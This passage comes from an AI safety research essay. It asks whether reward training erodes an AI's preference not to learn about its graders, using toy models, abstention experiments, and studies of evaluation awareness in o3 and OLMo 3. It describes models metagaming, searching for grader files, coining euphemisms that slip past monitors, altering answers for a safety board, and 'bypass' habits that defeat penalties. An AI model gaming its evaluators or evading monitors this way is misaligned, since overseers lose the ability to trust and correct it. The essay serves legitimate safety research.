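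An AI might not see the evidence that the basement leaves, but the status of 333 follows from arithmetic that every mathematician uses. Facts about overseers are mostly like the basement. They show up in scores, instructions and the choice of tasks, to a degree that depends on what the system has to predict.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a case with the same structure. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and does not want it to treat them differently because of their race. In this invented example, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and therefore their grades. If the model sees the school, race has no value of information, because it affects grades only through the school. Yet every optimal model would respond to race, in the sense that changing an applicant's race could change the school and therefore the prediction.

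This is a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy responds to a fact, whether or not the agent sees it directly. Such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows still leads from the fact to the decision after the useless observations are removed from the diagram. To remove the incentive, the university would also have to hide the high school from the model, which would make the predictions less accurate.

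The engineering AI could be in the same position. If it reads nothing about its reviewers but sees the scores they gave its earlier brackets, their tastes affect its next design through those scores. It could obey a rule against thinking about reviewers and still produce different brackets for different reviewers. Hiding the scores would remove this influence, but the AI would lose its best evidence about which brackets are good.

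### What tasks and answers reveal about people

A system can also learn about people from its tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant make the case for AI without human models in *Thoughts on Human Models*, but they concede that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people reveal a little about why people set them. The task of designing a public transport system is hard to specify without modelling humans, because the system is for passengers. Even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers.

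This slightly weakens the conclusion about machine-checked proofs. The diagram assumed an ideal agent, for whom the theorem and the rules settle which proofs are valid. A real system has to search for a proof in limited time. A problem from a student competition probably has a fairly short solution that uses familiar methods, so facts about the problem-setter can help the system decide where to look, even though they don't affect which proofs the checker accepts.

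Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered whether designers could benefit from withholding such information in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). He worried that an AI system trained on human feedback to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say, which he calls the instrumental policy, instead of reporting what it believes. If the system knew too little about people to predict their answers, honest answers might be easier to learn.

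Christiano doubted that this would work. From human artefacts, the system would learn something about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them, and it could build on that knowledge. Training might then produce something between honest answers and predictions of human answers. He thought a moderate leak might be harmless, but it would make him "quite uncomfortable".

His other objection applies even if nothing leaks from the environment. The training questions alone give the system enough information to learn to translate from its own picture of the world into the picture that people have. Suppose reviewers ask the engineering AI whether each of thousands of brackets is sound, and they reward answers that match their own. If they call a bracket sound when it has a crack deep inside but not when the crack is on the surface, the AI can learn from the pattern of rewards that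 they cannot see inside the metal, without reading any documents about reviewers.

Christiano also compared the approach to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by keeping its workings secret. He distrusted any method whose safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated AI. He was more hopeful about using other AI systems in the training process to make it too complex for the AI to reason about. He likened this to hiding a secret key rather than the design of the lock.

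He did grant that hiding information defeats his specific arguments for why honest answers would be hard to learn, and he was willing to return to the idea if other approaches failed. His objections also concern hiding facts from a system that would use them if it could. A system with an ignorance preference might learn what its reviewers overlook and still not act on it. But in the cracked brackets example, the training that teaches the AI what reviewers overlook also rewards it for using that knowledge.

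### Learning one subject and not another

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, formalized the problem. Her model has a domain D that the system should learn, such as engineering, and a domain E that it should not, such as human behaviour. The two are correlated, so learning about D tends to teach the system about E. The question is how little a system can learn about E while still doing well in D.

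In the simplest version, the designer chooses a learning algorithm A, which studies n examples from D and produces a predictor. An adversary who knows A then chooses an algorithm B, which receives that predictor and m examples from E, and tries to make predictions about E. The designer's payoff is

−(expected error of A on D) + α × (expected error of B on E),

where α is a positive number that sets how much the designer values ignorance compared with accuracy. The interesting case is when m is zero or much smaller than n, so that the adversary has to rely on whatever the predictor gives away.

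Kosoy gives an example in which a small loss of accuracy makes complete secrecy possible. Suppose a system must learn which of many alloys pass a certain test. Each alloy's result is fixed but as random as a coin toss, so the system can only memorise the results it has seen. The choice of alloys in the training data reveals something about the company's plans, although the results themselves don't.

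If accuracy is all that matters, the system should give the memorised result for an alloy it has seen and answer ½ for any other. But every answer of ½ then identifies an alloy that was missing from the data, and an adversary can use the pattern to infer the company's plans. If the system instead tosses a coin once for each unfamiliar alloy and repeats that result whenever it is asked about the alloy, its answers are all zeros and ones. The adversary then cannot tell the memorised results from the invented ones and learns nothing about the plans.

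With squared error, answering ½ gives an error of 0.25, while tossing a coin gives 0.5 on average. If 90% of the questions are about familiar alloys, tossing a coin instead of answering ½ on the rest raises the average error from 0.025 to 0.05. This increase disappears as the system sees more alloys, provided that their number is finite.

The trick works because the results themselves carry no information about E. But past scores from the engineering AI's reviewers are evidence about both good brackets and the reviewers' tastes, so the AI cannot replace them with coin tosses without losing some information it needs about brackets.

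Kosoy also considered this version too paranoid because it protects against an outsider who studies the trained system, while the danger may come from the system itself. An AI might store its knowledge of E in a scrambled form that it can use but an outsider cannot read.

Her second version therefore adds "antitraining". The algorithm receives examples from D that it should learn from and examples from E that it should not. With enough data, its error on D must come within a set margin, ε, of the lowest possible error. Among the algorithms that meet this requirement, the best is the one whose predictor helps least with E. To measure that, Kosoy imagines an ideal reasoner who knows only that the predictor is accurate on D to within ε and who has seen a few examples from E. The larger this reasoner's expected error on E, the more ignorant the predictor is.

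The few examples matter because a system may represent E in its own internal language. Without them, the reasoner might do badly on E just because it could not find the relevant knowledge in the predictor. With them, it should find a translation much faster than it could learn E from scratch.

In one of Kosoy's illustrations, the same mathematical rule governs both domains, D and E, apart from a change of coordinates, but the data for each lie near a different flat surface in a larger space. A good algorithm would use the forbidden examples to find E's surface and then fit the rule only on D's surface. It would be accurate about D but learn nothing that carries over to E.

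Kosoy's model defines the problem but does not show how much accuracy a system must give up when the domains are closely connected. Antitraining also needs examples of the forbidden subject, so designers would have to know in advance what to exclude. For cases where they do not, Kosoy suggests an algorithm whose predictor retains as little information as possible about its training data while still predicting well. The engineering AI would then discard whatever it did not need, but it would keep any fact about its graders that improved its score.

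### Tasks far from people

Some scientific work may create very little pressure to learn about overseers. AlphaFold, an AI from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. A program can score a prediction by comparing it with the shape measured in laboratories. The sequence and the laws of physics largely determine the right answer, so information about the developers would add almost nothing. Laboratories may make characteristic errors or study some kinds of protein more than others, but these patterns are weak clues, and a system could learn them without any concept of a laboratory.

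Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, has used AlphaFold to argue that a system can do at least some advanced science with little knowledge of people. He thinks how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. For example, a sales or marketing system has to understand people no matter who trains it, whereas a physics system does not.

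Shah agrees that the kind of feedback still affects how much a physics system learns about people. If developers reward only correct results, the feedback can be nearly independent of people. If they also judge how the system reasons, the feedback reflects their own ideas of good reasoning, and the system will learn something about them. As a rough illustration with an invented number, he suggested that judging the reasoning could multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, while adding only about 1% to a system for sales. Developers who supervise a scientific AI's reasoning may therefore teach it about its supervisors.

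Even a system that is scored automatically can have reasons to learn about things outside its task. *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a forum post based on an idea from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, proposes training a system against a second network that tries to extract forbidden knowledge from it. One of its examples is an AI that does engineering inside a sealed box. A commenter warns that such an AI could still face strong pressure to learn obvious facts about what is just outside the box, and weaker pressure to learn about anything more distant. For the engineering AI, the program that runs the load test is just outside the box, and the people who wrote that program are further away.

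AlphaFold is also a specialist. Shah himself would probably bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because human reasoning is such a convenient source. A company that wants one system for all its engineering work will also want it to write reports, interpret vague requests and produce designs that clients like. People judge the results of those tasks, so knowing about the judges helps the system do them well, even if a program scores the brackets.

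## How reward training changes a preference that costs reward

The argument's third premise is that reinforcement learning weakens an ignorance preference that reduces the AI's reward. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but one can calculate the effect on a very simple policy, and researchers have measured how reward training changes a similar disposition, the habit of answering "I don't know" instead of guessing.

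### A toy model of erosion

Imagine that the engineering AI makes only one choice. On each task it either consults the excluded facts, by opening the load-test file, or leaves the file closed. It consults with probability q, which depends on a single parameter, θ:

q = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The AI opens the file on half of tasks if θ is 0 and on 1% of tasks if θ is about −4.6, so a strong ignorance preference corresponds to a very negative θ.

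A bracket that passes the test earns a reward of 1, and a bracket that fails earns 0. Brackets pass at some rate s when the file stays closed, and consulting the file raises that rate by Δ. The expected reward is s + qΔ, and the gradient, which is how steeply the expected reward rises with θ, is

q(1 − q)Δ.

The more useful the file is, the harder training pushes the AI towards opening it. The push is also proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the AI opens the file. This factor is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when q is 0.01. The push is weak when q is small because only the attempts in which the AI opens the file show that opening it increases reward.

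Let η be the learning rate, which sets how far θ moves in response to a given gradient. Then θ rises at the rate ηq(1 − q)Δ. Near zero, q also responds sluggishly to changes in θ, which brings in the same factor again, so q rises at the rate ηΔq²(1 − q)². Adding up the time for every small step from a starting value q₀ to 0.5 gives

T = [1/q₀ − 1/(1 − q₀) + 2 ln((1 − q₀)/q₀)] / (ηΔ).

For q₀ = 0.01, the terms in the square brackets are 100 − 1.01 + 9.19, or about 108. The last column below uses η = 0.1 and Δ = 0.10, which means that opening the file helps one bracket in ten to pass. Each update is one unit of training time.

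| Share of tasks on which the AI first opens the file | Time until it opens the file half the time | Number of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13/(ηΔ) | 1,300 |
| 1% | 108/(ηΔ) | 10,800 |
| 0.1% | 1,013/(ηΔ) | 101,300 |

A stronger preference takes much longer to erode. An AI that initially breaks its preference a tenth as often as another takes about nine times as long to reach the halfway mark.

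The decline would also be easy to miss, because a developer who checked midway through training would find the preference nearly as strong as at the start. An AI that starts by opening the file on 1% of tasks takes almost half of the 10,800 updates to reach 2%, and 88% of them to reach 10%. It then goes from 10% to 50% in about 1,300 updates.

The preference erodes proportionally more slowly if the excluded facts are worth less reward. Claude Opus 4.6 got three answers on BrowseComp because of leaks, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.0024. At that Δ, every time in the table would be 42 times as long. In the toy model, rewards for the eight leaked answers it could find anyway would cancel out over many attempts, because attempts that don't use the leak earn the same reward on the same questions. In a short training run they might not cancel, and the AI could learn to use leaks by chance.

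### What the toy model leaves out

In the equations q is never exactly zero, so there is always some pressure, but real training uses a finite number of attempts. If the AI would open the file once in a million tasks and training consists of 100,000 tasks, there is roughly a 90% chance that it never opens the file. Training then has no such attempt to compare with the others, so it puts no pressure on the preference, however much the file is worth. Designers who could make a preference this strong before competence training began would have little reason to worry about direct erosion.

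The long delays also depend on the training algorithm. The table assumes plain gradient ascent, which moves θ in proportion to the gradient. The natural policy gradient rescales each update to compensate for how little q changes with θ near zero. In the toy model, θ then rises at the constant rate ηΔ, and q takes 4.6/(ηΔ) to reach one half from 1% and 6.9/(ηΔ) from 0.1%. A preference that is initially broken a tenth as often therefore lasts only one and a half times as long. Developers use algorithms that rescale updates in various ways, so the exact numbers in the table don't apply to any real system. But in real systems too, a rarely broken preference erodes more slowly, and one never broken in training is safe from this kind of pressure.

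Training can also weaken the preference indirectly, because a neural network does not store it in a separate parameter. Client briefs often bury a requirement in an attachment, so competence training might teach the engineering AI to read everything in a project folder before it starts. If the load-test file is in that folder, this habit makes the AI more likely to open it, even if it has never opened the file and so has never gained from it. In the toy model, this would appear as a rise in θ that does not come from Δ. Once q is large enough for the AI to open the file occasionally, the ordinary pressure from Δ takes over.

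### Fining the AI for looking

Developers could deduct points whenever they catch the AI consulting the excluded facts. If a monitor catches a fraction d of these cases and the fine is c, the gradient becomes

q(1 − q)(Δ − dc).

Erosion continues while the expected fine, dc, is less than Δ. If it is greater, the gradient changes sign and training strengthens the preference. With Δ = 0.10 and a monitor that catches one case in five, the fine must exceed 0.5, which is half the reward for a passing bracket. If the monitor catches one case in 50, the fine must exceed 5.

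A monitor may also wrongly flag a fraction f of the attempts in which the AI left the file closed. Those attempts then lose points too, and the condition becomes (d − f)c > Δ. No fine is large enough if the monitor flags these attempts as often as those in which the AI opened the file. With a monitor that catches 20% of real cases and flags 5% of innocent ones, the fine must exceed about 0.67 instead of 0.5.

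Even an adequate penalty reduces rare behaviour slowly, because its effect is also multiplied by q(1 − q). With dc = 0.20 and Δ = 0.10, the net push against consulting is as strong as the original push towards it. Training would need 10,800 updates to bring q from 50% to 1%, and another 90,500 to reach 0.1%. The penalty also applies only to consulting that the monitor can detect, so it favours any version of the AI that consults without leaving a trace.

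### Erosion, bypass and forgetting

Erosion requires that the AI sometimes breaks its preference and scores better when it does. Bypass does not, and the toy model can include it with a second behaviour. Let p be the probability that the engineering AI thins the metal between three particular directions out of habit, without opening the file. If the habit works as well as the file, and having both is no better than having one, the expected reward is

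s + Δ[1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)].

The push towards opening the file is now q(1 − q)(1 − p)Δ, so it shrinks as the habit of thinning the metal grows. Suppose the AI starts by opening the file on 1% of tasks and thinning the metal on 5%. Thinning reaches 50% of tasks after about 25/(ηΔ) units of time, less than a quarter of the time erosion would have needed. When thinning reaches 99%, the AI still opens the file on only about 1.4% of tasks.

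Bypass therefore protects the ignorance preference from erosion but defeats its purpose. A developer who counted how often the AI opened the file would conclude that the preference had survived training. A penalty for opening the file would make the problem slightly worse, because it would not discourage bypass and would make opening the file less attractive by comparison.

A preference can also fade when consulting the excluded facts would not increase reward. If no training task gives the AI a chance to consult them, the preference has no effect on reward, but updates for other tasks still change the parameters that encode it. Machine-learning researchers have long known that networks lose old abilities in this way as they learn new ones, a problem they call catastrophic forgetting.

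Forgetting has no built-in direction, but it tends to weaken a strong preference because an AI that almost never looks can start looking much more often but only slightly less often. Suppose θ starts at −4.6, where q is 1%, and is equally likely to rise or fall by 1. Then q becomes either 2.7% or 0.4%, for an average of about 1.5%.

An experiment could tell the three processes apart by training two copies of one AI on different sets of bracket tasks. The first copy's load test covers every angle, so an AI that designs for every angle gains nothing from the file. The second copy's test covers only three angles. If both copies open the file more often after training, the cause is forgetting or a spillover from some other habit. Erosion would make only the second copy open it more often. Bypass would leave both copies avoiding the file, but the second copy's brackets would be thin where the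 test applies no load.

Designers would need different remedies for forgetting, erosion and bypass. Occasional practice at leaving the file alone might prevent forgetting, but it would stop erosion only if it earned enough reward to outweigh Δ, and it would not affect bypass.

### What reward training did to "I don't know"

The closest experiments study abstention, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Graders commonly give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Compared with abstaining, guessing therefore raises a model's score, on average, by its chance of being right. That chance corresponds to Δ and is positive for any question with an answer, so abstaining never scores better than guessing and usually scores worse.

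Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four openly available language models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and added an instruction to each problem to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. On solvable problems, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. On unsolvable problems, only "I don't know" earned 1. Standard training contained no unsolvable problems, so abstaining never earned a reward.

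They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that detail, many answers are possible. A model that had received standard training assumed there were 18 numbers on the board and answered 37.

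On 600 unsolvable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other models' abstention rates also fell, and most were close to zero after standard training.

This is good evidence that reward training can weaken a disposition that lowers reward. But Shi and colleagues counted an abstention only if the model ended its answer with the exact words "I don't know" in a box. If a model explained that the problem lacked information but boxed something else, they counted it as having answered, so part of the decline could be a change in how models phrase their doubts.

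The result also supports the worry about spillover. Standard training included only solvable problems, so it penalised abstention only on those, yet the models stopped abstaining on unsolvable problems too. An ignorance preference might similarly weaken in situations that training never presents.

But abstention was a weak disposition to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already answered 70% of the unsolvable word problems, whereas designers would want an ignorance preference that almost never fails. In the toy model, q takes about 13/(ηΔ) to rise from 70% to 92%, roughly an eighth of the time it takes to rise from 1% to 50%. The speed at which these models stopped abstaining is therefore a poor guide to how long a strong preference would last.

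*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of abstention and a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and some about events too recent for the model to know. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", saying that it was unsure, or pointing out what was missing. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

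Models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects their reasoning training emphasised. They also often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. So in some cases training seems to have left a model able to detect the gap in a question but less likely to abstain because of it. Letting the models reason for longer made their answers more accurate but generally made them abstain even less.

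The 24% figure is only partly relevant to the effects of reward, because the two reasoning models in that comparison learned by imitating worked examples from other systems, not directly from rewards. A comparison of training stages in Tülu 3, a family of open models, comes closer to the case of the engineering AI. Its developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The model first imitated good responses, then learned from people's preferences between responses, and finally received rewards for answers that a program could verify as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues found that these stages together made the model more likely to abstain on most types of question, but that the last stage reduced abstention.

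Models do not simply learn to abstain as they become more capable. Across Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on how well they abstained. Carefully written instructions helped, but the researchers did not think they fixed the underlying weakness.

### Restoring abstention

Shi and colleagues also tested a remedy. They had a language model make some of the competition problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact or making it vague. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with these and left the reward rule unchanged. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unsolvable word problems, compared with 8% after standard training and 30% originally. It also learned to abstain outside mathematics. It abstained on 99% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, compared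 with 9% after standard training.

Accuracy on five sets of solvable problems fell by between 0 and 7 percentage points. It fell from 90% to 85% on a set of school-level problems and stayed at 72% on a set of 500 harder ones. The seven-point loss was on a set of only 40 problems, so it amounts to about three problems. Some loss is unsurprising, because a faulty rewritten problem that is still solvable teaches a model to give up on something it could have done. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and found that 13% were faulty.

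The remedy mostly failed on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When 10% of its training problems were unsolvable, it abstained on 4% of the unsolvable word problems, compared with none after standard training. It learned to abstain reliably only when unsolvable problems made up 30% or more of its training. The toy model suggests this may be because training can reward only behavior that a model sometimes produces, whether that is breaking a preference or saying "I don't know". A model that rarely abstains and rarely meets an unsolvable problem will seldom abstain on one, so training will seldom reward it for doing so.

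Increasing the share of unsolvable problems in training also lowered accuracy on solvable ones further. When half the training problems were unsolvable, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of unsolvable problems, but its average accuracy on solvable ones was 45%, compared with 55% when training contained no unsolvable problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) got better results from a small model by changing both the preparation and the reward. They first had a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 imitate about 4,600 worked examples, some of which included an abstention and the reason for it. They then used reinforcement learning on a set of problems, about 30% of which were unsolvable. Because the model had already practised abstaining, it produced abstentions that the training could reward.

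Under their rule, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" on a solvable problem earns −1. On an unsolvable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and the model earns another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. A separate model checks the explanation.

The extra 0.7 for naming the missing fact considerably changes when a model should abstain. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a problem if it is solvable, and let a be the probability that it is. Guessing earns 0.5a on average. A bare "I don't know" earns 0.3(1 − a) − a, which is better only if a is below about 17%. An abstention that also names the missing fact earns (1 − a) − a, which is better whenever a is below 40%. So a model that can explain why a problem is unsolvable has reason to abstain when it is 60% sure that it is unsolvable, while one that can't should wait until it is 83% sure.

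The trained model abstained far more appropriately than the starting model and remained strong on solvable problems. On unsolvable ones, it was competitive with DeepSeek-R1, a vastly larger reasoning model. Together with the results from the 10% mixture, this shows that reinforcement learning does not inevitably destroy a disposition to abstain. It did so when abstention earned no reward, but strengthened the disposition when abstention was rewarded, as the toy model predicts when the gradient changes sign.

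### How often frontier models guess

Current frontier models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. A model that answers half the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a rate of 100%. If it abstained on the rest instead, its rate would be zero.

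The following rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
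| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The most capable models don't consistently guess the most, which suggests that competence training doesn't always wear restraint away. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked highest on Artificial Analysis's overall index when it appeared, and it had the second-lowest guessing rate of any model tested. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

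Other releases showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the overall index but guessed more often. Carbon's share of correct answers was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 4% to 11%.

Restraint sometimes came with lower accuracy. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's accuracy at 50%, five percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of that class. Argon may have lost some of those points only because it made fewer lucky guesses.

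Whether a model benefits from not answering when it is unsure depends on the scoring. The test's net score adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Those figures imply that Claude answered about 65% of the questions correctly and about 17% incorrectly, compared with 58% and fewer than 5% for Carbon. If only correct answers had counted, Claude would have scored higher than Carbon.

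The company's overall index also gives developers a reason to discourage guessing. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate makes up 5%. For a model that knows half the answers and seldom guesses, a wrong guess lowers the index about as much as a right one raises it.

None of this isolates the effect of reward training. The models differ in data, size and much else, and we can't infer from the rates alone which training stage raised or lowered them. The spread does show that a very capable model can hold back from guessing most of the time.

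### Where the comparison with abstention breaks down

A model that says "I don't know" when it does not know is telling the truth, so abstaining is compatible with accuracy. A model that gets better at judging its own knowledge can abstain more appropriately and also answer more questions correctly. An AI with an ignorance preference, however, has to avoid a truth that is available and useful. The engineering AI would have to design without considering the load test, even when it could easily find out which angles the test covers. Better judgement about what is worth knowing would only make it clearer what the AI loses by doing this.

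The two dispositions also respond differently to better scoring. Deducting points for wrong answers makes abstention the best choice for a model that is unsure, and the grader only needs to see the answers. No similar change to how a three-angle load test scores brackets would make ignoring the three angles the best choice for the AI. Developers can extend the test to every angle, which removes the advantage of consulting the three, or they can penalise the AI for consulting them.

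Such a penalty requires knowing when the AI has consulted the excluded facts. In the abstention experiments, the researchers had a label for every problem showing whether it was solvable, and a program could check the response against it. A thin bracket has no label showing its cause. The AI might have opened the file, worked out the three angles from past scores, or made an honest mistake. In the toy model, d is close to 1 for abstention and could be very low for an ignorance preference. The success of the 10% mixture is therefore weak evidence that a similar mixture would preserve an ignorance preference.

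In another respect, abstention is harder to preserve than an ignorance preference. Every mathematics problem gives a model a chance to guess, and the models guessed most of the time even before training. Many engineering tasks would give the AI no chance to learn about its graders, and a well-established preference might lead it to pass up nearly all the chances that did arise. Reward training would then have far fewer violations to reinforce than it had in the experiments with "I don't know".

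## What capability training has done to models' awareness of oversight

The experiments on "I don't know" show how reward training can weaken a habit of holding back, but they did not involve facts about graders. Other researchers have measured how often models think about tests, graders and monitors at different points in training. None of these models had an ignorance preference, so the results can show whether competence training makes models think about oversight more often, but not whether it would weaken a preference against doing so.

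Most of the measurements rely on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Another AI model reads this text and flags passages about tests or grading. A model has evaluation awareness if it recognises that it is being tested. This awareness is verbalised if the model mentions it in its reasoning, and unverbalised if only its internal activity reveals it.

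### o3 before its safety training

In their study of metagaming, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in its training. During this period, reinforcement learning rewarded capability, and the model had not yet had any safety training. Some of their tests were alignment tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by lying or falsifying a record. The share of responses in which the model recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Training had included no such tests, so the model had not learned to spot them through practice.

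On capability tests, which were hard engineering problems, that share stayed at zero throughout, so the model had not learned to call every test an alignment test. But metagaming, which includes thinking about any kind of hidden grader, rose on both alignment and capability tests. The rise on capability tests is more relevant to the engineering AI, because its work would closely resemble those problems. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that more recent training runs show a similar increase.

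To detect metagaming, researchers gave one AI grader general instructions for any test and gave others instructions for particular tests. They then looked closely at five scenarios. In one, the model privately answers a survey that will help decide what it may do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrade if the answers look too power-seeking. A version of the model from late in training reasoned: "Hence we must decide what to answer to board to maximize final reward." The scenario includes the board but offers no "final reward".

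Longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention a grader, does not explain the whole increase in metagaming. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

In at least one scenario, incentives affected how much a model reasoned about its evaluation. The model learns that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over the course of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw no such increase in a version where scoring below the threshold blocks deployment, although the model recognized just as well that it was being evaluated.

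This fits the theory of the value of information, which holds that a fact is worth knowing only if it could change a choice. When a low score blocks deployment, a model does best to answer well whether it cares about its score or its deployment, so it gains nothing by thinking about the evaluators. If a high score blocks deployment instead, the two aims conflict. Tasks in which good work always has good consequences may therefore create little pressure to think about overseers, although one scenario is weak evidence for a general rule.

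### More attention, but no better recognition

Schoen and Nitishinskaya showed the model records of AI systems at work and asked which came from evaluations. Its accuracy did not significantly improve over this stretch of training. They suggest that training changed how readily oversight came up in the model's reasoning more than how well the model could recognise it.

This makes the study more relevant to an ignorance preference, which has to work in models that already have some knowledge of graders. o3's knowledge of graders seems to have changed little, while its tendency to think about them grew.

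The model's theories were often confused. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give an example in which it wrongly answered a direct question about whether its developers were using the exchange to oversee it. In the five scenarios, it also mentioned "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, more often than it mentioned OpenAI, using the word loosely for things to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. Wrong theories may not help a model much in gaming a test, but a working ignorance preference would stop it from theorising at all.

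The change also led the model to search its surroundings more and more, over training, for a grader it assumed was there. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, said the late copy looked quite regularly for files with names like grader.py. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and worked with OpenAI on these tests. For the engineering AI, the equivalent would be searching for the load-test file.

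Some of the metagaming was hard to find because the model came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it from outside the scenario. It rarely used these words early in this stretch of training, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed the pattern only after extensive manual review. Developers who penalized the engineering AI whenever its reasoning mentioned a "grader" would miss these cases and would need a larger penalty to make up for them.

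### Did the extra attention pay?

According to the argument for erosion, training strengthens attention to graders because that attention brings more reward. The o3 study does not test this directly. Successful reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, remained very rare across the training environments in this period, so it probably does not explain the rise.

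Thinking about graders might have improved models' honest work. A programmer who expects hidden tests will check more unusual inputs, and a model might do the same. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not measure how much reward models got from metagaming. Metagaming might also have spread from some other habit that training rewarded, such as thinking carefully about what a task requires.

The extra attention did not make the model consistently better or worse behaved. In the survey scenario, the rate of misaligned actions, such as giving the board altered answers, fluctuated but ended close to where it began. In many other alignment tests, the rate rose or stayed high. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign that the model had become generally malicious, including in two further sets of questions designed to detect this.

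Awareness of being tested can still influence what a model does. Hobbhahn described an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages about being in an evaluation, and less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The effects were only partial, perhaps because a model can remain aware of a test after researchers delete the sentence that mentions it.

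### OLMo 3, stage by stage

Outsiders can rarely tell which stage of training produced a model's awareness, but the developers of the open OLMo 3 models released copies from every stage. They also released OLMo 3.1, whose 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on the same data as its predecessor, with about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. An earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that the newer model verbalised evaluation awareness roughly twice as often as its predecessor.

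In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked the model's awareness of being tested across the stages of its training. They gave the copy from each stage the same 444 prompts, eight times each. The prompts came from five safety benchmarks and included harmful requests and attempts to trick the model into complying. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's chains of thought mentioned a possible test.

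OLMo mentioned possible tests much more often once it began learning to imitate worked examples. It probably learned this from the examples, which came from DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model. Bharadwaj and Kirk checked 6,735 safety prompts from this stage of training and found that 21% of DeepSeek-R1's responses mentioned a possible test.

Awareness then dropped sharply when the model learned from pairs of better and worse responses, even though 8% of the better responses mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the worse ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that this happened because 8% was still far below the rate the model had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and most of the responses it now learned to prefer didn't mention tests.

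Reinforcement learning came next, with rewards for answers that could be checked, and awareness rose again on all five benchmarks. Across ten copies of OLMo 3.1 from this stage, the rate grew about 1.5 times on average. It grew 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, which had the most realistic prompts and where the model mentioned tests least often.

Nobody has yet given a model an ignorance preference and then tested whether further training erodes it, but the last two training stages come closer to that experiment than most evidence does. One stage made the model less inclined to mention tests, and reinforcement learning then partly reversed this. However, the earlier drop was a side effect of the data, not the result of an attempt to make the model averse to the subject. A deliberately trained preference might have been much stronger.

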